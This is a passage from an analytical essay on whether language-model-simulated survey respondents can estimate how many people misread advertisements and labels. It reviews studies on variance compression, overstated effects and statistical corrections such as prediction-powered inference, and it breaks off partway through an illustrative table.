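The middle row of the table is the most realistic. Suppose the 20% who often misread the text are in a hurry and the other 80% are careful. If every simulated reader behaves like a careful one, the simulation gives a misreading rate of 5% instead of 15%.

Misreaders could disappear from the simulation even if a fifth of the persona prompts describe someone in a hurry, because the model still receives the whole text. Their absence would also be hard to notice, because a researcher who checked the simulation against an attentive panel would find a perfect match.

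The spread ratio would be little help, because it does not measure how far losing the hurried group moves the average toward accuracy. If the tendency to misread follows a bell curve of the same width within each group, misreading rates of 5% and 55% put the two groups' averages 1.77 standard deviations apart. Removing the hurried group then lowers the overall spread to 0.82 of its original value. That is a smaller loss than in the earlier example, where the ratio was 0.70, yet the misreading rate falls further, to 5% instead of 6.9%. Someone who knew only the ratio and assumed a single bell curve would expect about 10%.

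A simulation can include the hurried readers and still get their rate of misreading wrong, because models tend to give each profile a typical answer, as Suchecki and Florès found. In this example, 55% of hurried readers misread the text. If the model always gives each profile's more likely answer, all the hurried readers misread the text and none of the careful ones do, for a total of 20%. If the true rate among hurried readers were 45%, the true overall rate would be 13%, but the simulated rate would be zero.

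Conventional statistical methods can have this problem too. Park and colleagues also trained a statistical classifier to predict each person's answers from their demographics and other survey answers, and its predictions had a spread ratio of 0.85. Any method that gives its best guess for each person will tend to miss people whose answers differ from that guess.

### Ten thousand simulated readers

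In the example with only careful readers, increasing the number of simulated readers from 100 to 10,000 reduces the typical error only from 10.2 percentage points to 10.0. The usual 95% interval around 5% runs from 0.7% to 9.3% with 100 readers and from 4.6% to 5.4% with 10,000, and neither interval contains the true figure of 15%.

Survey researchers call this the big data paradox. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined two surveys with more than 10,000 respondents each and found that a large biased sample produces an interval that is centered on the wrong value and far too narrow. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows for an election poll that when the people who respond differ from those who don't, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. In the careful-reader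 example, the ten-point error is about 4.6 standard errors with 100 readers and 46 with 10,000, so the larger survey looks far more certain even though its error is the same size.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) measured this problem in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* Using questions that people had already answered, they looked for the largest number of simulated answers at which the interval still usually contained the human figure. From this they estimated how many real people a model is worth, as if its answers were drawn repeatedly from a small hidden panel. GPT-4o did best of eight models on US opinion questions, at about 58 people. On mathematics questions for middle-school pupils, which have right answers, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer.

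Most of the models were old, and reading a text is different from solving a mathematics problem. But a panel of 20 gives a sense of scale. If 15% of 20 real people misread a text, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 31%, which is too wide to show whether the rate is above 10%. By a similar calculation, the simulation that contains only careful readers is about as informative on this question as 18 people, because with more simulated readers than that, an interval centered on 5% no longer reaches 15%.

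Running the same personas again adds even less information than writing new ones. Keough drew 30 answers for each combination of profile, model and prompt style, 28,800 in all. He calculated that counting each answer as a separate person would make the standard errors four to seven times too small.

### Why a simulated control group does not fix the rate

Subtracting the error rate of a simulated control group removes errors that both groups make, but it cannot add misreaders who are missing from the simulation. If 5% of simulated readers misread the text, the difference from a control group is at most 5 percentage points, because the control group's error rate cannot fall below zero.

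The threshold model gives the same result for compression. Suppose that 20% of people accept a false claim after reading the text, compared with 5% in the control group, a difference of 15 points. At a spread ratio of 0.70, the simulated rates are 11.5% and 0.9%, a difference of 10.5 points. Adding the shift of half a standard deviation reduces the difference to 2.7 points.

Compression can also inflate a difference. At a ratio of 0.70, human misreading rates of 60% and 40% become simulated rates of 64% and 36%, so a difference of 20 points becomes 28. For small effects at that ratio, compression exaggerates the effect of the text when the misreading rate is between about 20% and 80%, and shrinks it outside that range. Most of the shares that the FTC and the courts have argued over are near or below 20%.

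All this assumes that simulated readers react to a change in wording as strongly as people do, but they may react more strongly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites large replication projects in which simulated effects were on average larger than human ones. Park and colleagues' experiments fit that pattern, with effects several times too large. A stronger reaction would counteract the loss of misreaders, but the two errors may differ in size, so a simulated difference of 10 points could correspond to a human difference of 15, or to one much smaller than 10.

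## Have simulated readers been tested on misleading claims, and do they ever overstate the error?

The most direct way to test the threshold model would be to repeat a real advertising survey with simulated readers. For example, a researcher could show the two Mylanta products to several hundred simulated shoppers and compare the share who expect relief all night with the share among the 432 real respondents. A brief search found no such study of an advertisement, a label or a trademark, though one may exist. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because without such a comparison we cannot tell whether a text that misleads 15% of people would mislead 2%, 15% or 30% of simulated readers.

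The idea has attracted interest. *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation* (Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri, 2026) considers simulated surveys as a first step in lawsuits, where experts use ordinary surveys to measure things such as trademark confusion. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis*, a report by the trademark association INTA and FTI Consulting, examines how AI could help trademark offices judge whether two marks are likely to confuse people. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) compares simulated and real consumers across 57 product surveys with 9,300 human responses, but those surveys asked how likely people were to buy a product. A shopper who thinks Barilla's wheat is Italian may be as keen on the pasta as one who knows better, so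 their answers would not show who misread the box.

The closest tests concern deceptive sales, false rumors, advertising copy, logos and words such as "possible". Most compare the average simulated response with the average human response, and these can match even when the simulation misses a minority of readers.

### Lies and hidden fees

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) reran three published experiments on how ordinary people judge legal questions, using up to eight language models in place of human participants. The models, which included GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both with and without persona prompts. Each answer came from a fresh session, so a model's judgment of one version of a story could not affect its judgment of another.

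The first experiment, originally by Christopher Jaeger, described accidents that someone could have prevented by taking a precaution. People blamed that person much more for skipping a common precaution than a rare one, but the precaution's cost made little difference. In the second, by Roseanna Sommers, a customer buys something only to earn reward points, and the clerk lies either about what the item is or about whether it earns points. People said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also said the customer had consented more fully when the clerk told that lie. With persona prompts, the models' combined answers showed the same patterns, but the differences were often larger or smaller than in people's answers.

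| Difference between two versions of the story | People | Models | Models ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame when the precaution is common, not rare | 4.98 | 9.71 | 1.9 |
| Blame when the precaution is cheap, not expensive | 1.11 | 4.41 | 4.0 |
| How much the lie mattered: points, not item | 0.85 | 1.40 | 1.6 |
| How far the customer consented: points, not item | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

*Blame is on a 21-point scale, the other answers on a 7-point scale.*

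The models overstated three of the differences and shrank the other to a third of its size. The last two rows come from the same experiment, so a researcher could not correct the results by multiplying them all by one number.

The third experiment, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, comes closest to a deception case. In it, a consumer who was promised no fees discovers a $2.99 charge on every payment, allowed only by the fine print. Respondents rated how far the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. All eight models gave enforcement the highest ratings and fairness the lowest, as laypeople did. Each model had an average rating for each of the three questions, and 23 of these 24 averages were within one standard deviation of the lay average.

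One standard deviation is a loose criterion, though. In the threshold model, moving the average that far turns a 15% minority into 2% or 49%, depending on the direction. Arbel also checked whether the models were closer to laypeople than to respondents from Harvard and Yale law schools. Five of the eight were, which could easily be chance.

A larger problem is that respondents learn the truth from these stories. Everyone in the third experiment knows that the fee exists, so nobody has to work it out from a "no fee" flyer. The experiments therefore measure how people judge a deception, but not how many people would fall for it.

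Arbel nevertheless proposes that regulators use simulations to test disclosures and labels, such as "made from natural fruit". The method is designed to show which way answers move when the wording changes. It might correctly show that this phrase leads more shoppers to expect whole fruit. But a label that misleads an extra 3% of people and one that misleads an extra 20% would both give that result, and only the second clearly reaches the range that the FTC has accepted. Arbel acknowledges that models are better at identifying what matters to people than how much it matters, and a rule about a significant minority depends more on how much.

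### Who believes a false claim?

Surveys of false beliefs come closer to counting misled people. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used three such surveys. In one, 486 Americans rated five false health claims, including that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. In another, 377 Americans agreed or disagreed with three misleading climate memes. In the third, 708 South Koreans rated five political rumors from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers gave several models a profile of each participant, covering demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people the participant talked to, and asked the models to answer as that participant.

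These surveys record whether people accept a specific false claim, so a simulation of them could show whether it also produces people who believe the claim. Believing a rumor differs from misreading a text, though, because many participants had probably made up their minds before the survey. Choi and colleagues also don't report how strongly the simulated participants believed the claims. They report only how far apart the human and simulated answers were, which does not show whether the simulation had too many believers or too few.

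It does limit how large the error could be, because it reports the earth mover's distance, which is how far the answers would have to move, on average, to turn the simulated distribution into the real one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two averages cannot differ by more than this distance. Real people accepted about half of the climate claims, and the distance ranged from 0.04 to 0.44 depending on the model and the prompt. So the best simulation got the average share of accepted claims right to within 4 percentage points, while the worst may have missed it by up to 44. The good result is only weak evidence about minorities, because between 40% and 59% of people believed each climate claim, and compression barely changes a rate that close to half.

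The health survey gives weak evidence about the direction of the error. People's average belief was 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, or 0.19 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the distance would have been about 0.19 if every simulated participant had firmly rejected every claim. The open-weight model Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, answering without reasoning first, had a distance of 0.18 to 0.19 in all three prompt formats. Near-total disbelief would produce this figure and would fit the over-accuracy that models show in reading tests, but an equally large error towards belief would also produce it. Other models came much closer to people. For instance, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast had a distance of about 0.05 in two of the formats.

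Even that small distance does not show that the simulation reproduced a minority of believers, because the researchers averaged each participant's belief over the five claims. The average rating of the Bluetooth claim was only 1.33, so few people can have believed it. If a simulation left out all of them and got everything else right, the average over all five claims would fall by about 0.01 on the rescaled scale, which is too little to notice in the distances the paper reports.

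The simulated answers were very predictable, which is the clearest sign that simulations miss some of the people who believe misleading claims. The table shows how much of the variation in belief Choi and colleagues could predict from the profiles.

| Survey | People | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 7% | 83% |
| Climate | 10% | 76% |
| Pandemic politics | 23% | 74% |

Some real people believe misleading claims even though nothing in their profile predicts it, such as people who trust scientists and read health news every week. In the simulations, belief mostly followed the profile. These figures overstate the problem, because the researchers averaged all the models' answers before this analysis, which cancels out much of the random variation. But Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern in individual models, so averaging probably doesn't explain all of it.

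The models were also poor at distinguishing people who believe a claim from those who merely share it. In the health survey, the correlation between belief and willingness to share was 0.61 for people and 0.93 for the simulated participants, though averaging over models also inflates the simulated figure. The distinction matters when sharing is used as a stand-in for being misled, since some people share stories they do not believe.

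### What an advertisement suggests

In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) studied what a fashion-conscious buyer would conclude from the slogan and product description that the outdoor-clothing company Patagonia used for its outerwear. The clothes could be chic or functional, and durable or not, which gives four combinations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each estimated the probability of every combination ten times. The researchers also showed 55 people the combinations in pairs and asked which one the buyer would find more likely.

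To turn these choices into probabilities, Dütting and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each option *i* a strength *λ*ᵢ and assumes that

P(people choose *i* over *j*) = e^(*λ*ᵢ) / (e^(*λ*ᵢ) + e^(*λ*ⱼ))

They then rescaled the strengths into a single set of probabilities for the whole group. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to these probabilities, and Claude's estimates ranked the four combinations in the same order.

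This is the only one of these tests that measures what an advertisement's wording conveys, and its result is encouraging for simulation. But it cannot reveal a misled minority, because the method combines all 55 people's beliefs into one. Suppose the group's probability that the clothes are not durable is 15%. Everyone might think there is a 15% chance, or 15% of people might be sure the clothes are not durable while the rest are sure they are. The average is the same in both cases, though a regulator would care about the second.

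The human benchmark has other weaknesses. Participants were guessing what another kind of buyer would think, so their own misreadings may not have shown up. The Bradley-Terry model also treats agreement between people as confidence. If all 55 participants thought one combination was only slightly more likely than the others, they would all choose it every time, and the formula would give it a probability near 100%. The close match could therefore be partly luck, particularly as the test used only one advertisement. Dütting and colleagues call the test preliminary. They also note that the models' answers varied less than people's, although ten repeated answers from one model are not really comparable with answers from 55 people.

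Simulated consumers have done worse with images, which can also mislead. Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, reran six published marketing experiments with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, two of OpenAI's smaller models. In one of the original experiments, people expected a sofa to be more comfortable when the brand's logo was round than when it was angular. Both models always recognized the feature that the experiment varied, but neither reproduced more than two of the six effects.

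In the sofa experiment, GPT-4o-mini reversed the human result. It rated the sofa with the angular logo 6.8 for comfort and the one with the round logo 6.5, and its explanations linked angular shapes with better support. GPT-5.4-mini got this effect right. Tsai and Lai did not repeat the experiments with new human participants, and some of the original effects may be hard to reproduce with people too.

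The answers also varied far too little. The models' average spread ratios were between 0.34 and 0.50, even though each simulated consumer had its own age and gender. In one condition, every simulated consumer rated the sofa's durability at 7. In the threshold model, ratios this low would shrink a 15% minority to between 0.1% and 2%.

Tsai and Lai then included the original article's results in the prompt, in effect telling the model what people had answered. With this prompt, GPT-5.4-mini reproduced six of seven effects (the sofa experiment counts twice because it measured both comfort and durability), but the average spread ratio stayed below 0.50 for both models.

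### A word that people read in two ways

Many claims depend on a vague word such as "possible" or "likely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability, from 0 to 100, each of 11 such expressions conveys, and compared the answers with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and closely matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher numbers than people did for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

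An average of 37 describes few actual readers, because the human studies found that people fall into two groups, one that takes "possible" to mean a chance near zero and one that takes it to mean about 50%. If the groups' averages were 5 and 50, an overall average of 37 would put about 29% of people in the lower group. The models' average falls well within the upper group. The models' answers varied more for "possible" than for any other expression, but Petridis and colleagues do not report how many, if any, were near zero.

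A simulation that leaves out the lower group could make the misreading rate too low or too high. Suppose a leaflet says that a side effect is "possible", and half of all patients get it. The 29% of readers who think the chance is near zero have misread the leaflet, but a simulation in which everyone answers 50% would put the misreading rate at zero, which is 29 points too low. Now suppose that only 2% of patients get the side effect. The lower group is roughly right and the other 71% greatly overestimate the risk, but the same simulation would put the misreading rate at 100%, which is 29 points too high.

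The models were also more consistent than people. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their probabilities would add up to 100%. People's averages add up to 85% and the models' to about 96%. This resembles over-accuracy, although the question has no single right answer. The models answered without persona prompts, so the results show how they interpret these words by default, not how well they can imitate a particular reader.

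### When a simulation finds too many misreaders

Models often react too strongly to whatever an experiment changes, as they did in Arbel's study and in Park and colleagues' study. Simulated readers that did the same could overstate a misreading. The threshold model gives an idea of how much. Suppose 5% of people hold a false belief about a product before they see its label, 15% hold it afterwards, and the simulation has a spread ratio of 0.70.

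| Simulated readers | Misreading rate with the label |
|---|---|
| React to the label as strongly as people do | 6.9% |
| React twice as strongly | 27% |
| React twice as strongly, and are half a standard deviation more accurate | 9% |

*Illustrative rates from the threshold model. The true rate is 15%.*

The simulation could give less than half the true rate or nearly double it, depending on which faults it has. Someone who knew only that the answers were compressed could not tell whether the rate was too low or too high.

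Models may also react to things that people ignore. In Arbel's first experiment, the cost of the precaution changed people's answers by 1.1 points, which could be chance, but changed the models' answers by 4.4 points. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal writing that cost should matter, or that the original study, with 99 participants, was too small to detect a real effect. A larger study might well find an effect in people, but it would probably be smaller than 4.4 points, because the 95% confidence interval for people ends at about 2.6.

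Persona prompts reduced the models' exaggerated reaction to cost, which was 6.8 points without them, but did not eliminate the exaggeration. They also increased the reaction to how common the precaution was, from 8.5 points to 9.7. Describing simulated readers in more detail therefore doesn't reliably make their reactions more like those of real readers.

GPT-4o-mini's explanation of the angular logo is the clearest example of an inference that the model drew and people did not. The inference was sensible, since a firm sofa may support the back better. If an image or phrase has several reasonable associations, a model may produce one that few shoppers would think of, which could lead to a false finding that a harmless label misleads people.

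Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found something similar in their employee survey, which tested whether some attitudes affected others indirectly, through a third. Of the seven indirect links that were not statistically significant in the human data, four were significant in the models' combined answers. The combined answers formed a much larger sample, which makes weak links easier to detect, so a few of the four might also be significant in a larger survey of people. But if models connect ideas more tightly than people do, they might also infer Italian wheat from "Italy's #1 Brand" more readily than real shoppers do.

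Stereotyping may also lead simulations to overstate the error. Choi and colleagues found that the models gave too much weight to attitudes and habits, especially trust in science, political leaning and social media use. Passages they retrieved from an open model's training data often discussed misinformation together with some of these traits. Models may learn the connection from such passages, although the researchers did not establish this. A simulation could therefore report too many misreaders among people who distrust science and too few among everyone else. Its estimate would then be too high for an advertisement aimed at people who distrust science, even if it undercounted misreaders in the general public.

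The few results on education and skill suggest that simulated readers don't exaggerate the errors of people with little education. The Lithuanian models understated the difference between education levels, and Panda's least skilled persona read charts as well as the most skilled one. Work that Arbel describes still gives some reason to expect exaggeration. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson asked members of a group to answer as themselves and outsiders to answer as they imagined a member would. In some cases, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the group's own answers. A simulated reader who left school early might likewise make the mistakes that a graduate expects such a person to make.

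Simulations of whole surveys can also produce overestimates. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* found that simulated answers to a consumer survey differed from real ones by 19.8 percentage points on average, and that they overestimated heavy consumption and purchases of particular brands. Verasight runs surveys of real people, so it has an interest in finding fault with simulated ones. Keough's simulated patients were also too likely to need treatment for depression. Neither study tested how people read a text, but a 20-point error in a misreading rate would be about as large as the highest shares the FTC has cited as a significant minority.

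## Can the missing misreaders be put back?

Researchers have tried to make simulated readers err more like people, using methods from an extra sentence in the prompt to statistical corrections based on new human answers. A method can restore the average misreading rate and still assign the errors to the wrong texts or readers. Suppose one text in ten misleads 60% of its readers and the other nine mislead 10%, for an average of 15%. A simulation that reports 15% for every text gets the average right, but a developer could not use it to find the misleading text. It also would not help with a text aimed at patients if it spread the errors evenly over patients and everyone else.

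### Asking for mistakes

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to answer as a weak reader. Balog and Bakken, whose simulated Norwegian pupils had answered almost everything correctly, rewrote the prompt to describe a below-average reader who gets about two in three questions right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. The new prompt barely changed Llama 3.3 70B's average score, which went from 27.9 percentage points above the real pupils' average to 27.7. It reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's gap from 28.5 points to 7.3.

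The researchers also tried changing correct answers to wrong ones at random after the model had finished. If the simulated average is *a* and the pupils' average is *h*, each correct answer has to flip with probability (*a* − *h*) / *a*, which is about 29% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The simulated average then matches the pupils' average by construction. But a correct answer is as likely to flip on an easy question as on a hard one, so the flips add no information about which questions confuse children. The rank correlation between simulated and real difficulty fell from 0.22 to 0.09.

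Both methods require the researcher to know the human error rate in advance. Balog and Bakken knew how well the pupils had done, but the error rate for a new advertisement is unknown until a survey measures it.

### A reader with a small memory

Balog and Bakken's own simulator limits how much of the text the model can use. In the first stage, the prompt says that a young reader cannot remember everything, and the model writes down at most four facts from the text without answering any questions. Software then removes the text. In the second stage, the model answers using only those facts, so if a question depends on any other fact, the simulated pupil has to guess or rely on general knowledge. The limit of four comes from psychological research on how many items adults can hold in mind at once, so the method needs no data from the readers it simulates.

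In one variant, the model gets the question first and notes at most two facts that seem relevant, like a pupil scanning the page for an answer. In another, the model lists 12 important facts and software randomly keeps four. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that came closest to the pupils' scores with the four-fact method.

| Simulated pupils | Gap in average score, in points | Divergence from pupils' scores | Correlation with pupils on question difficulty |
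|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona prompt | 28.5 | 0.713 | 0.290 |
| Told to be a weak reader | 7.3 | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Correct answers flipped at random | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.266 |
| Four facts, chosen by the model | 3.1 | 0.086 | 0.304 |
| Four facts, kept at random | 3.0 | 0.100 | 0.316 |
| Two facts, chosen with the question in view | 23.8 | 0.470 | 0.454 |
| *Other half of the real pupils* | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.895 |

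The four-fact reader removes almost nine tenths of the gap and of the divergence, but the correlation with real difficulty barely changes. The squared correlations mean that the simulation accounts for about 9% of the variation in difficulty between questions, while one group of real pupils accounts for 80% of the variation found in another. The simulated pupils now make roughly the right number of mistakes, but mostly on the wrong questions. With the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the correlation fell slightly. Random flipping achieves nearly the same divergence, so a low divergence is not evidence that the errors resemble human ones.

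Reading with the question in view gave the best correlation, though it was only slightly higher than the 0.41 for random guessing. The average score was still far too high, presumably because a capable model can often answer correctly from two well-chosen facts. On the 82 questions that required pupils to connect or reflect on parts of the text, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.59 and the gap fell from 29 points to 13. This is the most promising result in the study because these questions are the closest to the inferences that misleading texts lead readers to make, although it rests on few questions.

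Keeping four random facts works about as well as letting the model choose the four, which suggests that how much a reader retains matters more here than which facts they retain. The random four still came from the model's list of important facts, so the comparison does not cover readers who remember trivia and miss the main point. For a label, which facts a reader retains could matter a great deal, because a shopper's conclusion may depend on whether they noticed one line of small print.

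Balog and Bakken acknowledge that their simulated reader stores accurate paraphrases, whereas a child may misunderstand or misremember. The front of Barilla's pasta box easily fits into four facts, but the model might store "Italy's #1 Brand of Pasta" as "this is the best-selling pasta brand in Italy", which would remove the misleading wording before anyone asked about the ingredients. A long but perfectly clear lease would lose most of its contents and look confusing. The method can reproduce readers who miss a disclosure, if the disclosure is among the facts that drop out, but it is poorly suited to simulating readers who see every word and draw the wrong conclusion.

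### Rating answers given in free text

Some variation may disappear because researchers ask models for a number. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier and colleagues had simulated shoppers say in their own words how likely they were to buy a product, then used software to convert each answer into a rating from 1 to 5. They call this method semantic similarity rating.

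The conversion uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that software can calculate how similar two texts are. The researchers wrote a reference statement for each point on the scale, such as "It's very likely that I'd buy it" for 5. If *γ*ᵣ is the similarity between the shopper's answer and statement *r*, and *γ*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest of the five similarities, the probability of rating *r* is essentially

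P(*r*) = (*γ*ᵣ − *γ*ₘᵢₙ) / Σₖ(*γ*ₖ − *γ*ₘᵢₙ)

For example, similarities of 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.70 become probabilities of 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33%.

When GPT-4o gave ratings directly, it nearly always chose the middle of the scale. Its ratings scored 0.26 against those of real shoppers, on a measure where 1 means the two distributions are identical. Semantic similarity rating raised the score to 0.88. Two of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products like those in the surveys, and the others work for PyMC Labs. They adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit the 57 surveys on which they tested the method, so it may do less well on others.

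Much of the restored spread could come from the conversion. If every simulated shopper in the example above wrote the same sentence, the results would still show a third of them giving the top rating. One of Maier and colleagues' tests supports this concern. When they left all personal details out of the prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the distribution of ratings came closer to the human one, with its score rising from 0.80 to 0.91. But the simulation became much worse at ranking the products by how much people liked them, and its correlation with the human data fell from 92% to 50% of the highest value that noise in that data allows.

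*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) compared this conversion, which uses semantic similarity, with having a language model rate the free text. Semantic similarity produced about four times as much variance (0.87, compared with 0.21 to 0.23). But on 69 test answers, it gave the expected rating only 65% to 77% of the time, compared with 83% to 87% for the language models. Some of the extra variance may therefore be conversion error. Writing the reference statements in everyday rather than formal language raised accuracy by 29 points.

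The conversion could count readers as misled when they weren't. A simulated shopper might correctly write that Barilla is the top pasta brand in Italy. This answer might have a similarity of 0.80 to "the brand is popular in Italy", 0.70 to "the ingredients come from Italy" and 0.60 to "I don't know". The formula would then record a one-in-three chance that the shopper misread the box. Free text is still useful for measuring misreading, but someone has to check what each answer claims.

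### Training on real mistakes

The richer personas and fine-tuning in Park and colleagues' study brought simulated opinions closer to real ones, but to reproduce misreadings, a model needs information about people's errors. Research on mathematics teaching shows that a model can predict where people will struggle without predicting which mistakes they will make. The simulated students in *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) predicted the difficulty of questions well, with correlations of up to 0.75 to 0.82 depending on the grade. But their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31% to 47% of questions, modestly above chance. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) also reports moderate success at predicting students' most common wrong answer, but most models did no better than chance at picking the least common one.

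In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on real students' records in two stages. For mathematics, they first trained it on 23,400 records pooled from 200 students, from which it could learn common mistakes. They then made a separate copy for each of 15 other students and trained it on about 150 of that student's records. On new four-option questions, the trained copies picked the same option as the student 63.8% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the small model without this training and 61.2% for GPT-5.4 prompted with information about the student.

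That is a small advantage over prompting, and because the score includes questions the student answered correctly, it does not show how often the simulators reproduced a mistake. The gains were larger in chess, where the simulators predicted a player's next move 51.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4, but the simulators had a thousand records per player to learn from.

StudentSim also trains its simulators to respond to a tutor. After an explanation, the simulators switched to the correct mathematics answer 91.8% of the time, and Yang and colleagues count every switch as a success, whether or not the real student would have made it. This may be useful for training AI tutors, the simulators' intended purpose, but it is a drawback for a survey of misreaders because simulated students already tend to drop a mistake at the first objection.

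Training can also make a model continue a mistake instead of correcting it. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, gave models faulty reasoning written by GPT-3.5 playing students, with the final answer removed, and told them to continue it without fixing it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the simulated student's wrong answer 22% of the time and the correct answer 70% of the time. A much smaller Llama model, trained on 2,220 examples, reached the wrong answer 70% of the time and the correct one only 5%. Training can therefore suppress a model's tendency to correct errors, but the study doesn't show that the errors are human, and the researchers supplied the mistake each time.

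*Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) confirms that solving problems and simulating students' answers are different abilities. One model it tested solved 74% of a set of mathematics problems but correctly simulated students' answers only 41% of the time. Another possible remedy is to build persona prompts from the patterns in real students' answers, as *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) does. The prompt then describes what a group tends to get wrong, not only its age or schooling.

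A comparable simulator of misled shoppers would need thousands of records of the false claims people took from many different texts. Barilla's detailed survey covers only one phrase. A model trained on records from many texts might learn that shoppers confuse a brand's nationality with the origin of its ingredients, and apply this to olive oil or chocolate. There is less reason to expect it to predict a kind of misreading that no earlier survey recorded.

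### Correcting the simulation with a small human sample

If the researcher can ask some people about the text itself, statistics offers a more dependable remedy. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, apply a method called prediction-powered inference. The researcher simulates a large group and recruits a small human sample from the same population. The model also answers as each person in the sample. If *y* is a person's real answer and *ŷ* the simulated one, each coded 1 for a misreading and 0 otherwise, then

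estimated rate = (average *ŷ* in the large group) + (average of *y* − *ŷ* in the human sample)

Suppose 3% of 10,000 simulated shoppers misread a label. In a sample of 200 real shoppers, 30 (15%) misread it, but only eight (4%) of their simulated counterparts do. The correction is 15 − 4 = 11 points, and the corrected rate is 3 + 11 = 14%. This is slightly lower than the human figure because the simulated rate is higher for the sample than for the 10,000, which suggests that these 200 people were a little more prone to misreading than the population. The model's low average affects both simulated figures, so it cancels out.

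The precision of the estimate depends on whether the model identifies the right people. With the 200 people alone, the standard error is 2.5 points. If six of the eight simulated misreaders match people who really misread the label, the standard error of the corrected estimate falls to 2.4 points, about what 215 people would give without a model. If only one of the eight does, it rises to 2.9 points, and the researcher would do better to ignore the simulation.

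To guard against this, researchers can multiply every simulated answer by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With the best weight and a very large simulated group, *n* people give about as precise an estimate as *n* / (1 − *R*²) people would alone, where *R* is the correlation between real and simulated answers. In the better case above, *R* is 0.34, so the 200 people are equivalent to about 227. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the method helps only if the correlation and the human sample are large enough, because the researcher has to estimate the weight from that same small sample. With no correlation, the method does worse than the human sample alone.

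The gains so far have been small. Across 83 questions about opinions and health, Wei and Zhu found that the best language-model predictions added less than 3% to the effective sample size on average, compared with about 7% to 12% for conventional statistical predictions trained on survey answers. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used 100 human answers to correct simulations of diet and opinion surveys. This cut the average error from 35–86% of the true value to 3–5%. But with the best weight, the simulated answers raised the effective sample size by only 1% to 7% on average, so the 100 human answers alone would have done almost as well. At full weight, the simulated answers reduced the effective sample size by a third or more.

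Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found that the best weight was zero for 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in another. The model's answers were of little use on questions where it gave nearly everyone the same one. In the extreme case, no simulated shopper misreads the label and every *ŷ* is zero. The formula then returns the correct rate of 15%, but that rate comes entirely from the human sample.

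Reweighting the simulated readers would not help either. Suchecki and Florès discuss a method by Leng and colleagues that gives more weight to the prompts and models whose answers best match a human benchmark. A weighted average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so if the simulated readers' misreading rates range from 0% to 8%, no weights will produce 15%.

### Who answers, and which texts they read

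The correction assumes that the human sample represents the intended readers. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) simulated surveys in which people's willingness to respond depends on the answer they would give. The corrected estimates stayed far from the true value, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained it. Surveys about misreading could easily have this problem, because shoppers too hurried to read a label may also be too hurried to take a survey.

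A correction for the whole population can also be wrong for part of it. Tigre and Souto cite an analysis by Krsteski and colleagues in which one correction reduced the error for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%. Data on smaller groups can help. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports that a correction based on a small real sample reduced the error for groups defined by sex and age by about 70% when tested on data it had not used. For an advertisement aimed at seriously ill patients, the researcher would need enough such patients in the human sample.

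Recruiting people for every text would remove most of the reason to simulate, so a developer may want to estimate the correction once and reuse it. The choice of texts then matters a great deal. Imagine a test set of 95 clear texts and five misleading ones:

| Texts | People who misread | Simulated readers who misread | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 clear | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| 5 misleading | 20% | 4% | 16 points |

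*Illustrative figures.*

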